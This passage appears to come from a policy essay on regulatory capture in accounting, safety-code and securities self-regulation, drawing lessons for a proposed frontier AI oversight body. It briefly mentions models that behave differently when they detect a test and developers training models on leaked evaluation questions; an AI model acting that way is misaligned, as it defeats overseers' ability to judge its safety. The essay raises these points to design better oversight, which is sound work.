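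The main disagreement was over how to account for the cost of dry wells. Under "successful efforts" accounting, a company that drills ten wells and finds oil in one deducts the cost of the nine dry wells from its profits at once. Under "full cost" accounting, it treats that cost as part of the cost of finding the oil and spreads it over later years. About half of the producers used each method. Small producers preferred full cost because successful efforts would make their earnings lower and more erratic, which could deter lenders and investors.

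In December 1977 FASB required all oil and gas companies to use successful efforts. Small producers campaigned against the standard and won help from members of Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas*. GAO's *Oil and Gas Accounting Standards*, published in August 1978, pointed to the need for comparable reporting. On August 31 the SEC announced that it would accept either method. FASB suspended its standard in February 1979, and companies may still choose between the two methods.

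The SEC's leaders said they acted for reasons of their own, though the outcome looks like a clear win for the small producers. *The SEC Decision Not to Support SFAS 19* draws on 1988 interviews with participants, including Harold Williams, the SEC's chairman at the time. It reports that Williams and two of his colleagues had substantive objections to the standard. They wanted producers to report the current value of their reserves instead, and the lobbying against FASB gave them an opening to propose that.

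The officials were defending their own decision ten years later, so their account deserves some caution, but it fits what the SEC did. When the SEC announced the decision in 1978, it also said it favored a new method based on current values. Some large companies disliked the idea, including Standard Oil of California, which called it radical, untested and impractical. The new method never displaced the other two, so the override mainly preserved the choice that small producers had wanted to keep. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require proof that the producers' pressure caused the decision, and the interviews make that harder to show.

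The SEC also had trouble explaining how it could overrule FASB and still support it. It argued that the 1975 energy law had given it an unusual duty to find a solution. But the same law had allowed it to rely on FASB, and some critics found the argument tortured.

### Stock options

The dispute over stock options went on for much longer, and the SEC never formally overruled anyone. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Under the rules of the time, a company usually recorded no expense for an option if the fixed price was at least the market price on the day it granted the option. Technology companies paid their staff heavily in options, so they reported profits without deducting a large part of their staff's pay.

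In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of stock options from their earnings. It had received more than 500 letters before it published the proposal. Employees held rallies in Silicon Valley, and the six largest accounting firms wrote jointly to express concern. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* records that bills to make the SEC reject the standard failed, but the Senate passed a nearly unanimous resolution urging FASB not to go ahead. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported FASB but now advised it not to risk its future over the issue.

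FASB backed down in December 1994, and its members acknowledged yielding to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994). The final standard, issued in October 1995, required companies to disclose the cost of options but let them leave it out when calculating profits. Levitt later told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that his advice was "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC. He had meant to protect FASB from Congress but came to fear that he had invited more interference.

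This is probably the accounting dispute that comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The technology companies had the most to gain and led the campaign, and FASB's own members conceded that they had given way to pressure. The opponents did have some real arguments, since granting an option costs no cash and its value is hard to estimate. Investors also got the information in the end, if they looked for it in the notes.

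FASB tried again after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and much of the opposition returned. A bill in Congress would have stopped the SEC from recognizing a standard that required companies to deduct options. At a Senate hearing in April 2004 (Los Angeles Times, 2004), Senator Barbara Boxer accused FASB's members of refusing to see the big picture. Senator Mike Enzi argued that valuing options would burden small businesses. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that intervention by Congress would encourage politicians abroad to do the same.

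This time the SEC firmly supported FASB, which issued the standard in December 2004. The SEC had the same legal powers over accounting standards as in 1994. Its support was not the only change, since some companies had begun to deduct options voluntarily and the scandals had made Congress warier of siding with executives. Still, the industry had kept a large cost out of its reported profits for about ten years, and the SEC had contributed to that only by giving private advice.

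### Fair value in the banking crisis

Fair value accounting, or "mark-to-market", requires a company to record certain assets at the price they would sell for today. In 2008 the markets for many mortgage-backed securities froze, and banks had to write them down by billions of dollars. Banks argued that the prices came from distressed sales and did not reflect what the securities were worth. Investors worried that banks would hide their losses if they could value the securities themselves.

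FASB had already partly accommodated the banks. On October 10, 2008, it issued guidance on valuing an asset whose market is not active, which is attached to *Testimony of Robert H. Herz* (2009), by FASB's chairman at the time. In December 2008 the SEC completed a study that Congress had ordered and recommended further changes, according to the *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*. FASB announced projects to improve fair value estimates in February 2009, but the banks wanted faster action.

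Financial firms had spent heavily to influence the fair value rules. The Columbia Journalism Review, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that a coalition of 31 financial firms and trade groups spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009, on fair value and other issues. The coalition also directed $286,000 in campaign contributions to legislators on a key committee.

Insurance Journal's *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009) reports that on March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told Herz, the FASB chairman, to produce new guidance within three weeks or face legislation. Herz had testified that it was not a standard-setter's job to dampen the economic effects of accurate accounts, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009). Under questioning, he first agreed to the timetable, then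 added that he would have to consult his colleagues.

Four days later, FASB proposed two changes. One concerned how to tell when a market is inactive and a sale distressed, and the other concerned how banks report more-than-temporary losses on securities. The public had about two weeks to comment. Comments closed on April 1, and FASB adopted the changes on April 2, three weeks after the hearing. One night is not long enough to read and weigh the final comments on a disputed standard, so it is hard to believe they affected the outcome.

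It is less clear who benefited from the change than who pressed for it. The bankers' association praised it, while an investors' panel called the political pressure unacceptable. The CFA Institute (2009), which represents investment professionals, had warned before the vote that weaker standards would make it harder to tell risky banks from sound ones. But the Los Angeles Times' *FASB relaxes accounting rules for banks on assets* reported that Citigroup expected no effect on its accounts and that the head of Bank of America expected a gain of pennies per share. Both banks had reason to play down the benefit, since they had just won the concession.

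The damage to the standard-setting process was clearer. *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value* describes auditors and investors who feared that politicians were dictating accounting standards. An expert panel later urged Congress to stay out of accounting rules, American Banker reported in *Congress To Quit Meddling In Accounting Rules*.

In 2009, Congress pressured FASB directly, so the SEC neither overruled FASB nor needed to. The SEC's legal authority over accounting standards did not protect FASB from that pressure.

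### A veto is enough to weaken a standard

Business wanted the more lenient accounting in all of these disputes, and it got its way each time until 2004. These are the famous cases, and the SEC has said it rarely refuses to accept a standard, so they don't show what usually happens. An oversight authority with less power over the text might still seem safer, because an industry would have less to gain by lobbying it.

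The SEC did not need power over the text of the standards to overrule the accountants on the tax credit and on oil and gas. Both times it let companies keep choosing their own method rather than writing a stricter or cleverer rule, and it could have done that with a power like FERC's, by sending each standard back. If it had rejected a standard on stock options, the old rule, under which companies recorded no expense for most options, would have stayed in place.

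An industry that is happy with the existing rules only needs someone to block new ones. Taking away the authority's power to write text doesn't prevent that blocking, and it removes the authority's main remedy when the private body's draft is too weak.

Which danger matters more depends on who controls the private body. FASB's members were independent of the companies they wrote rules for, so those companies had to go outside FASB to weaken a standard. Auditors made up most of the old Auditing Standards Board, so they could write the standards they wanted. An AI body will probably have developers on its board and developers' engineers among its drafters, since few other people know the technology well enough. It is therefore more likely to submit weak standards, or none, than strict ones that its supervisor weakens. That favors giving the supervisor the power to amend standards.

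### Combining the powers for frontier AI

Recognition alone, as with FASB, leaves the experts freest and gives politicians the fewest formal occasions to interfere. But it relies on the private body already being independent and willing to regulate. Approval and remand add a check, and they require less technical skill from the agency than amendment does, because the agency has to explain why a draft fails but doesn't have to write the replacement. For example, an agency could see that a testing standard doesn't cover models that behave differently when they detect a test, even if it didn't know how to design a better test. However, approval and remand leave the industry able to stall.

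Thomas would combine FERC's powers with the SEC's. The supervisor could ask the AI body to write a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline, and could impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. He reasons that without this threat, the body would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that meets the statute and then stopping. Developers would rather draft a rule themselves than live with an agency's version, so they would have a reason to finish on time. Some courts have also suggested that the Constitution requires the supervisor to have the power to edit the body's rules.

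This combination seems the best available choice, provided the supervisor's rule lapses when the supervisor approves an adequate replacement from the standard-setting body. Otherwise a hurried text by a less expert agency could last for decades, as the auditors' interim standards did.

Thomas worries that a politicized supervisor could use the power to take over the drafting. He would limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects the statute assigns to the standard-setter, require it to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its actions, and let courts settle disputes. When the SEC amends FINRA's rules, it already has to publish the text, give reasons and take comment. That procedure is a reasonable model, and the accounting disputes suggest how to adapt it.

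Deadlines should bind the supervisor as well as the standard-setting body, but the effect of missing one should depend on the rule. Under the SEC's procedure, a proposed rule is approved if the SEC misses its deadline, whether the rule tightens or loosens existing requirements. An AI law could let a rule that adds a safeguard take effect if the supervisor misses its deadline, and keep the old rule in force if the change would remove one. People will sometimes disagree about which kind a rule is. For example, a costly testing requirement might add little safety and mainly keep small developers out of the market. The supervisor would need the power to pause a rule for that reason, and like FERC, it should not defer to the industry's view of how a rule affects competition.

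Public comment periods need a minimum length. In 2009 FASB allowed only two weeks, which was too short for outsiders to study a technical proposal but long enough for banks that had been lobbying for months. AI will sometimes require faster action, for instance when a developer discovers that a released model can help with a serious attack. A FINRA rule can take effect immediately if the SEC finds this necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly, and the ordinary procedure then follows. An AI law should let the supervisor approve urgent rules in the same way, and each emergency rule should expire on a fixed date.

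The supervisor should have to give reasons for refusing a standard as well as for rewriting one, because a refusal can weaken the rules just as much. Those reasons should address the evidence that the private body relied on. The SEC gave reasons in 1978, but critics found them strained. A duty to explain therefore won't stop a determined agency, but it gives a court reasons to review.

Court review can also favor the industry if only developers can use it. They have the money and motive to challenge a strict standard, while there may be no one with a comparable motive to challenge a lax one. As far as the rules on who may sue permit, the founding law could allow the body's independent board members or a state attorney general to contest a decision that weakens a safeguard.

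None of these procedures would have caught Levitt's advice to FASB, because he gave it informally. A law could require the supervisor to publish its communications with the body about a pending standard, and require both to disclose their meetings with developers. Some officials would get around this, and some useful frank discussion would stop. But an official who wanted a weaker standard would have to say so publicly or break the law.

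The Cato Institute commentary objects that each added control brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Its remedy includes fixed deadlines for agency review, with the most demanding procedures reserved for decisions such as blocking a model's release. Changes to the text of standards could be handled the same way, with a short deadline for routine technical updates and the full procedure for rules written by the supervisor and any proposal to lower a safeguard.

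Congress can still override all of this, as it did on the tax credit in 1971 and threatened to do in 2009, and no founding law can prevent that. But the law can require the supervisor to report publicly on any bill that would weaken a standard, so that legislators hear an expert assessment before they vote. In 2004, open support from the SEC helped FASB withstand pressure from Congress.

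## Choosing who sits on the board, who votes and who pays

A company with an employee on the relevant committee, or enough votes at a meeting, can shape a rule before any official reads it. Companies had used these methods in two disputes over product safety codes that reached the US Supreme Court. A company needs to lobby the oversight authority only if the private body refuses what it wants.

### Capture inside a committee

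The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes hundreds of codes, and volunteers from industry and government do much of the work. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers. That code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a competitor, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a device that included a time delay.

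John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. As was routine, ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. Because he treated the reply as "unofficial", he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee.

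In the reply, sent on ASME's stationery, Hardin warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. The code did not support this warning, since a device placed high enough on the boiler could allow for the delay and still act in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction in March 1972. By May, James had become chairman of the subcommittee, and he reported its recommendation on the complaint. ASME conceded in its reply that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning James had suggested. After the Wall Street Journal covered the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded all its officials had acted properly. The investigation did not discover that James had helped write the original question, which came out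 when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though James and Hardin had not acted for ASME's benefit. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about its volunteers. The ruling matters for frontier AI because Thomas wants the founding law to include an antitrust exception, so that developers can coordinate on safety. A broad exception could remove the remedy that Hydrolevel used. Protecting only decisions that went through the full procedure would be safer, as would barring anyone from interpreting a standard when their employer has a stake in the answer.

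In the other case, companies won a vote by bringing their own voters. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law, often word for word. Around 1980 a manufacturer called Carlon wanted the code to permit plastic tubing for electrical wires, which would compete with steel tubing. One of the association's panels rejected the idea, then approved it subject to a vote at a membership meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

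Allied Tube & Conduit, a competitor of Carlon, recruited 155 members to vote at the meeting, including executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together, Allied and other steel companies recruited 230 voters to oppose plastic. Allied's own lawyer gave these figures at the oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). On May 20, 1980, the members rejected the plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390, so Carlon would have won if five of Allied's recruits had stayed away.

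Only 2.5% of the association's roughly 31,500 members voted. Allied's group made up half a percent of the membership but cast a fifth of the votes.

A jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process and set damages at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that antitrust law did not cover its actions because legislatures would later adopt the code, so it had only been trying to influence legislation. The appeals court rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by 7 to 2, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

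Allied may have been right that the tubing was dangerous in a fire. The lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence for this, and the association admitted the tubing to the code in 1984, but only for buildings of up to three stories. A fair vote might have gone the same way, but this vote was not evidence that the tubing was unsafe, because so many of the voters would have opposed it even if it were safe.

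The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standard-setters, has a rule that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. This common safeguard would not have helped much, because the steel companies had 29% of the votes at the meeting. It would have helped more to count only members who had joined before Carlon made its proposal, or to require a separate majority among people who sold neither product. An AI body could make both of those changes. Developers have far more engineers to send to meetings than universities or civil society groups do, so open attendance will favor them even if nobody tries to pack a vote.

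### How the NASD failed

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had a similar structural problem. Brokers organized it in 1939 to regulate trading outside the stock exchanges. In 1971 it founded Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that it owned, ran and policed, so it had to discipline the dealers its own market depended on.

These dealers, called market makers, offer to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price is the "inside spread", and investors pay it. With a spread of 25 cents, someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. At the time, dealers quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If they avoided the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), the inside spread could not be narrower than 25 cents.

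In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined the quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Odd-eighth quotes were almost nonexistent for 70 of them, including Apple. None of the innocent explanations they tested, such as differences in trading activity, could account for the pattern, which raised the question of whether dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

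Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that on May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on May 24 an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads. But since spreads could fall that much overnight, their earlier width was probably not a natural feature of the market.

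Some economists disagreed. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a favored dealer whether or not it is quoting the best price. A dealer that narrows the spread then wins little new business, so it has no reason to narrow it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why dealers needed to punish those that narrowed the spread anyway.

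In a report on the NASD, the SEC (1996) found that dealers had followed a pricing convention in more than 80% of US stocks on Nasdaq's main list before May 1994. If dealers' own spreads in a stock were 75 cents or more, they were to quote it only in even eighths. SEC staff listened to thousands of hours of recorded calls on traders' lines and took testimony from dealers. Traders who broke the convention got harassing phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, an anonymous private trading system whose prices did not affect what they charged the public. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that.

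The NASD had known about the problem for years. At a meeting in June 1990, members of its Trading Committee described the convention as an "ethic" and said that anyone who narrowed a spread would get phone calls about it. The committee decided this was a matter for a trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting those who competed on price. The NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study came out, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the finding. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication by paying $1,000.

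The NASD also enforced its rules unevenly. It rarely punished market makers for refusing to trade at the prices they had quoted. It brought six such cases against the larger firms from 1991 to 1994, then 13 in 1995 after learning that the SEC was concerned. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to policing small firms that used an automated system to trade against market makers, who disliked these firms. A committee made up mostly of people from market-making firms also delayed and restricted the membership applications of firms likely to use the system.

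The NASD's governance explains much of this. Its by-laws gave investors and other groups seats on the board but guaranteed member firms a majority. Below the board, local committees of members decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged the cases that staff brought. People from market-making firms held most of the seats on the committees central to discipline, so market makers had a large say in whether the NASD punished other market makers. A review the NASD commissioned from former senator Warren Rudman found that the Trading Committee, which recommended many of the rules, was "quite literally, a traders' committee".

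One group of members, rather than the brokerage industry as a whole, had captured the NASD, at the expense of other members and investors. The same could happen to a frontier AI body if its largest developers wrote rules that burdened startups or companies releasing open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Counting industry and public seats would not reveal this kind of capture.

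In 1996 the NASD accepted a censure from the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, and reorganized. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. It put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, each with equal numbers of industry and non-industry directors, and balanced the membership of several important committees. It took away the member committees' power to block disciplinary cases and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

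The new board's effect is hard to judge. Spreads on the best-known stocks had already fallen in 1994, two years before the reorganization, after two academics analyzed price data and newspapers reported their findings. The SEC had been able to amend the NASD's rules since 1975, and in its report it accepted some responsibility for preventing such conduct. Outsiders found the pattern because Nasdaq's quotes were available to researchers. They have no comparable data on most of what happens inside an AI developer, so public members of an AI board would have to rely more on what the body's own staff can see.

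### How many votes industry needs

Thomas reported in July 2026 that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent tie to one. FINRA's by-laws divide the elected industry seats among small, mid-sized and large firms, which makes it harder for the largest firms to fill them all.

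If all 22 vote, a majority is 12, so the industry governors need two public votes to pass a rule and one to block it, because an 11–11 tie defeats a proposal. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, assuming that industry votes as a bloc and a tie fails.

| Votes present | Public votes industry needs to pass a rule | Public votes industry needs to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 public, 10 industry | 2 | 1 |
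| 10 public, 10 industry (two public governors absent) | 1 | 0 |
| 9 public, 10 industry (three public governors absent) | 0 | 0 |
| 13 public, 10 industry | 2 | 2 |
| 14 public, 7 industry | 4 | 4 |

FINRA's chief executive also sits on the board. Counting that vote, industry members need two votes from other members to pass or block a rule.

If the industry is content with the existing rules, as the companies in most of the accounting disputes were, its power to block changes matters more than its power to pass them. A board with two more public members than industry members therefore gives less protection than it appears to, and an AI body would benefit considerably from one or two extra public seats. It could also require approval from a majority of the independent members present for any decision that removes or delays a safeguard, so that absences would no longer give developers control.

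Industry members do not always vote together, since their companies compete. But AI developers have financial ties that brokers mostly lacked. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. A founding law could treat companies with such ties as one member when allocating votes.

The count also depends on whether the public governors stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. Someone can meet FINRA's test on joining and later advise a company that sells to FINRA's members. An AI body would need yearly disclosure and a test that covers more than employment, because many researchers hold shares in a developer long after leaving it. A professor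 whose laboratory depends on free computing time from a developer also has a tie to that developer.

Whoever nominates the public governors can undo much of this. Thomas proposes that industry governors approve each candidate, which would probably give the board people whom developers respect. But a candidate would need six of the ten industry votes, so five industry governors could block anyone they considered too critical.

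### Whether members' backgrounds matter

Cutting a board member's ties to industry doesn't remove the outlook they acquired there. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied whether the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners predicted the kind of accounting standards FASB proposed. They used the large audit firms' comment letters to judge whether each proposal would make accounts more "relevant" (more useful for decisions) or more "reliable" (easier to verify).

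Allen and Ramanna found that FASB members with backgrounds in financial services were more likely to propose standards that increased relevance and reduced reliability, partly because they tended to favor fair value accounting. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party showed the opposite tendency, but only when financial backgrounds were left out of the analysis. The results held when any one standard-setter was removed from the data, so no single person accounted for them.

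This is evidence that board composition matters, but not that members from finance served their old employers, since banks fought hard against fair value accounting in 2009. The members may have sincerely preferred the methods they had worked with, or the people who appointed them may have wanted someone with those views. FASB members were also full-time and had left their previous jobs, so a rule against current business ties would not have changed the pattern.

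An AI board could have the same difficulty with people who honestly believe that their former company's approach to safety is the right one. The board should therefore include people from several technical traditions, and some from fields such as aviation safety or medicine, where regulators expect evidence before a product is released. Not all board members need to be AI researchers if the staff includes enough of them.

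### Job moves and cooling-off rules

A regulator's staff may go easy on a company that could later hire them, or they may be tougher because a record of tough, skilled enforcement makes them more valuable to employers. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher. For instance, the SEC recovered a larger share of investors' losses in their cases. However, there was some evidence that lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more lenient.

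The effects of job moves are harder to interpret for the PCAOB. If a firm's inspection results improve after it hires former PCAOB staff, its audits may have got better, the new employees may know which parts of an audit the inspectors look at, or both. Inspection reports alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a study of job moves also needs a separate measure of audit quality, such as how often the audited companies later correct their accounts.

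In one case the advantage clearly came from inside information. In 2015 a PCAOB employee joined KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. A colleague followed him, and another employee, still at the PCAOB and hoping for a job at KPMG, leaked later lists. KPMG staff used the information to go back over audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over the leaked lists and over cheating on training exams.

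A cooling-off rule makes people wait before moving between a regulator and the firms it regulates, or limits what they may do after moving. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars former PCAOB members from practicing before the board for a year and allows restrictions of up to a year on former staff. The Act doesn't stop either group from taking a job at an audit firm, so it did not prevent the moves to KPMG. Even a one-year ban on taking such jobs would have protected only information that went out of date within the year.

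For an AI body, the nearest equivalent would be leaked test questions. If a developer knew the questions used to check whether a model can help with a biological attack, it could train the model to do well on them without making it safer. The body should change its tests when someone with access to them leaves, and let only a few employees see each complete set. These measures protect the tests even if someone ignores a cooling-off rule.

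Long waiting periods would make it harder to recruit skilled engineers. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a skilled AI engineer's pay, so a two-year ban on returning to industry could cost one person $2 million. Few good engineers would accept that without compensation. A two-year wait before joining the body would also exclude people with experience of the newest systems. Board members and senior officials decide policy, so it would make sense to restrict them for longer and pay them during the wait. Junior technical staff could face a shorter restriction and a permanent ban on working on any case they had handled. Everyone should have to sell their shares in developers before they start, because those shares give them a reason to be lenient even if they never return to industry.

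### Four ways to pay for the body

The way a private standard-setter is funded can undermine even an independent board. Voluntary donations are the riskiest source. The auditors' Public Oversight Board had an impressive membership, but in 2000 the audit firms stopped its reviews by refusing to fund them. Even when donors keep paying, the people running a standard-setter may avoid projects that might upset them.

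Compulsory membership fees, like FINRA's, are more secure. A broker cannot legally trade with the public without paying them, so no single firm can threaten to leave. But members still share an interest in a small budget, and industry governors vote on it. The largest firms pay the most and may expect more attention in return.

A body can also keep the fines it collects. This makes it less dependent on the industry's goodwill, but gives it a reason to seek easy penalties from small firms and to prefer fines to remedies that would change a company's conduct. Its income would also fall if companies complied. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids these problems by requiring the PCAOB to spend its penalties on scholarships for accounting students. FINRA keeps its fines but spends them only on purposes such as investor education and one-off projects, and does not count them when setting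 employees' pay.

Section 109 relies instead on a support fee, which covers the budget approved by the SEC. Each company's share is proportional to its average market value over the previous year, so a company with 1% of the total would pay $3 million toward a $300 million fee. The payers are mostly the audit firms' clients, so the auditors cannot reduce the PCAOB's income by withholding payment. FASB's fee does come from the companies that follow its standards, but it is spread across thousands of them.

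Funding the PCAOB through a support fee gives the SEC power over its budget. The SEC approved about $362 million for 2026, roughly 9% less than the year before. A government that wanted weaker auditing rules could cut the budget without changing any standards, so a founding law should set a minimum budget and require published reasons for any cut.

The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and not let industry money fund the writing of safety specifications, though industry could pay for shared testing equipment. The Council compares companies funding their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits voluntary testing contracts well, since a developer could choose a lenient evaluator just as a borrower could choose a lenient agency. It fits a compulsory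 fee less well, because the developer cannot choose who receives it. The alternative is an annual appropriation from Congress, which developers can lobby against.

### A levy for frontier AI

Suppose five developers each pay a fifth of an AI body's $360 million budget. If one withdraws, the body immediately loses $72 million, or the pay of about 72 engineers at Thomas's benchmark. The other four could make up the difference, but each would then have more influence and could also threaten to withdraw.

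A small levy on computing spending would be much harder to use as a threat. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned capital spending. A 0.05% levy on that $725 billion would raise $362.5 million, almost exactly the PCAOB's 2026 budget and a little over a quarter of the roughly $1.3 billion that FINRA spends. Matching FINRA's spending would require a rate of about 0.18%.

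A company that planned to spend $200 billion would owe $100 million. To punish the body by cutting its contribution by a tenth, the company would have to cancel $20 billion of investment. The body would lose $10 million, less than 3% of its income.

Capital spending is only a rough measure of a company's part in frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and developers that rent their computing power might pay nothing directly. Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their infrastructure, including the developers that rent. But several of the largest providers also develop frontier models, so paying the levy would not justify giving them a say over the budget.

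Spending on AI could also fall sharply. At a fixed rate of 0.05%, a drop to $500 billion would cut the body's income to $250 million, perhaps when companies were also looking for savings in their own safety work. Under section 109, the budget is set first and the fee is calculated to cover it. An AI levy could work the same way, with the rate rising to 0.0725% to keep the income at $362.5 million. Thomas would set upper and lower limits on the levy, as a percentage of spending on computing, to prevent underfunding and unchecked growth. The upper limit should let the rate rise enough to offset a fall of this size, or the body should hold a reserve.

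A new body needs separate funding for its first year because it has expenses before it can collect any fees. Congress let the Treasury advance the PCAOB its start-up costs. If an AI body begins as a voluntary project, the largest developers will probably pay for its first staff and standards. Early standards can last a long time, as the auditors' interim standards did for two decades. A public loan, repaid from the levy, would avoid relying on developers for this early funding, at little cost to taxpayers.

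## Checking whether firms comply

Most of the PCAOB's staff work in inspections, according to George Kramer, a lawyer there for 12 years, in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Much of a secure budget therefore pays for people to check whether auditors follow the standards. The PCAOB is independent of the audit firms it inspects. FINRA, which brokers fund and help govern, also examines its members, but outsiders know its work best through its public records of individual brokers' misconduct.

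### How a PCAOB inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects those that audit fewer at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

Under PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors begin by choosing which completed audits to examine, and the firm has no say in the choice. They pick most audits because a serious error seems more likely there, and some at random so that firms can't predict the selection. At KPMG in 2025, they picked 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked four more to study topics such as work sent to offshore centers, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). Inspectors check only part of each audit, concentrating on the most complex areas and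 those where they have often found faults.

Inspectors then read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they still suspect one, they send the firm a written "comment form", and the firm can reply. Inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's managers or its books. They can judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

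The firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the PCAOB's board, and it can ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Part I of the report is public. Part I.A contains the most serious findings, which are audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Other sections cover lesser breaches of the standards and apparent breaches of the independence rules. The report names the audit firm but identifies the audited companies only by labels such as "Issuer A".

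Part II contains the criticisms of a firm's quality controls, which stay private if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. According to PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the staff look at whether the firm made a change that addresses the criticism, is soundly designed, was put into practice in time, and works. If the board isn't satisfied, it publishes the criticism unless the SEC overrules the board. PCAOB (2026) announced one such publication in March.

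For this test, the board asks only for good faith and "reasonable progress", so a firm can pass with a strong effort even if later inspections find the same kind of fault. The staff expect more from a firm whose faults keep recurring, but the public may still not hear of a weakness for years. Even 12 months would be too long for an AI developer, because it could release several models in that time under the same faulty procedure. An AI body could instead require a fix before the next release.

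Inspectors can refer a matter to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC, who must then build a separate case before a firm can be penalized. At the rate Jha reports, about 180 of the audits examined in 2025 had Part I.A deficiencies. The PCAOB finalized 37 enforcement actions that year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, and many of those presumably concerned older work. For most firms, the main consequences of a deficiency are probably embarrassment and the work of correcting it.

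### The largest firms' results

The table shows the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

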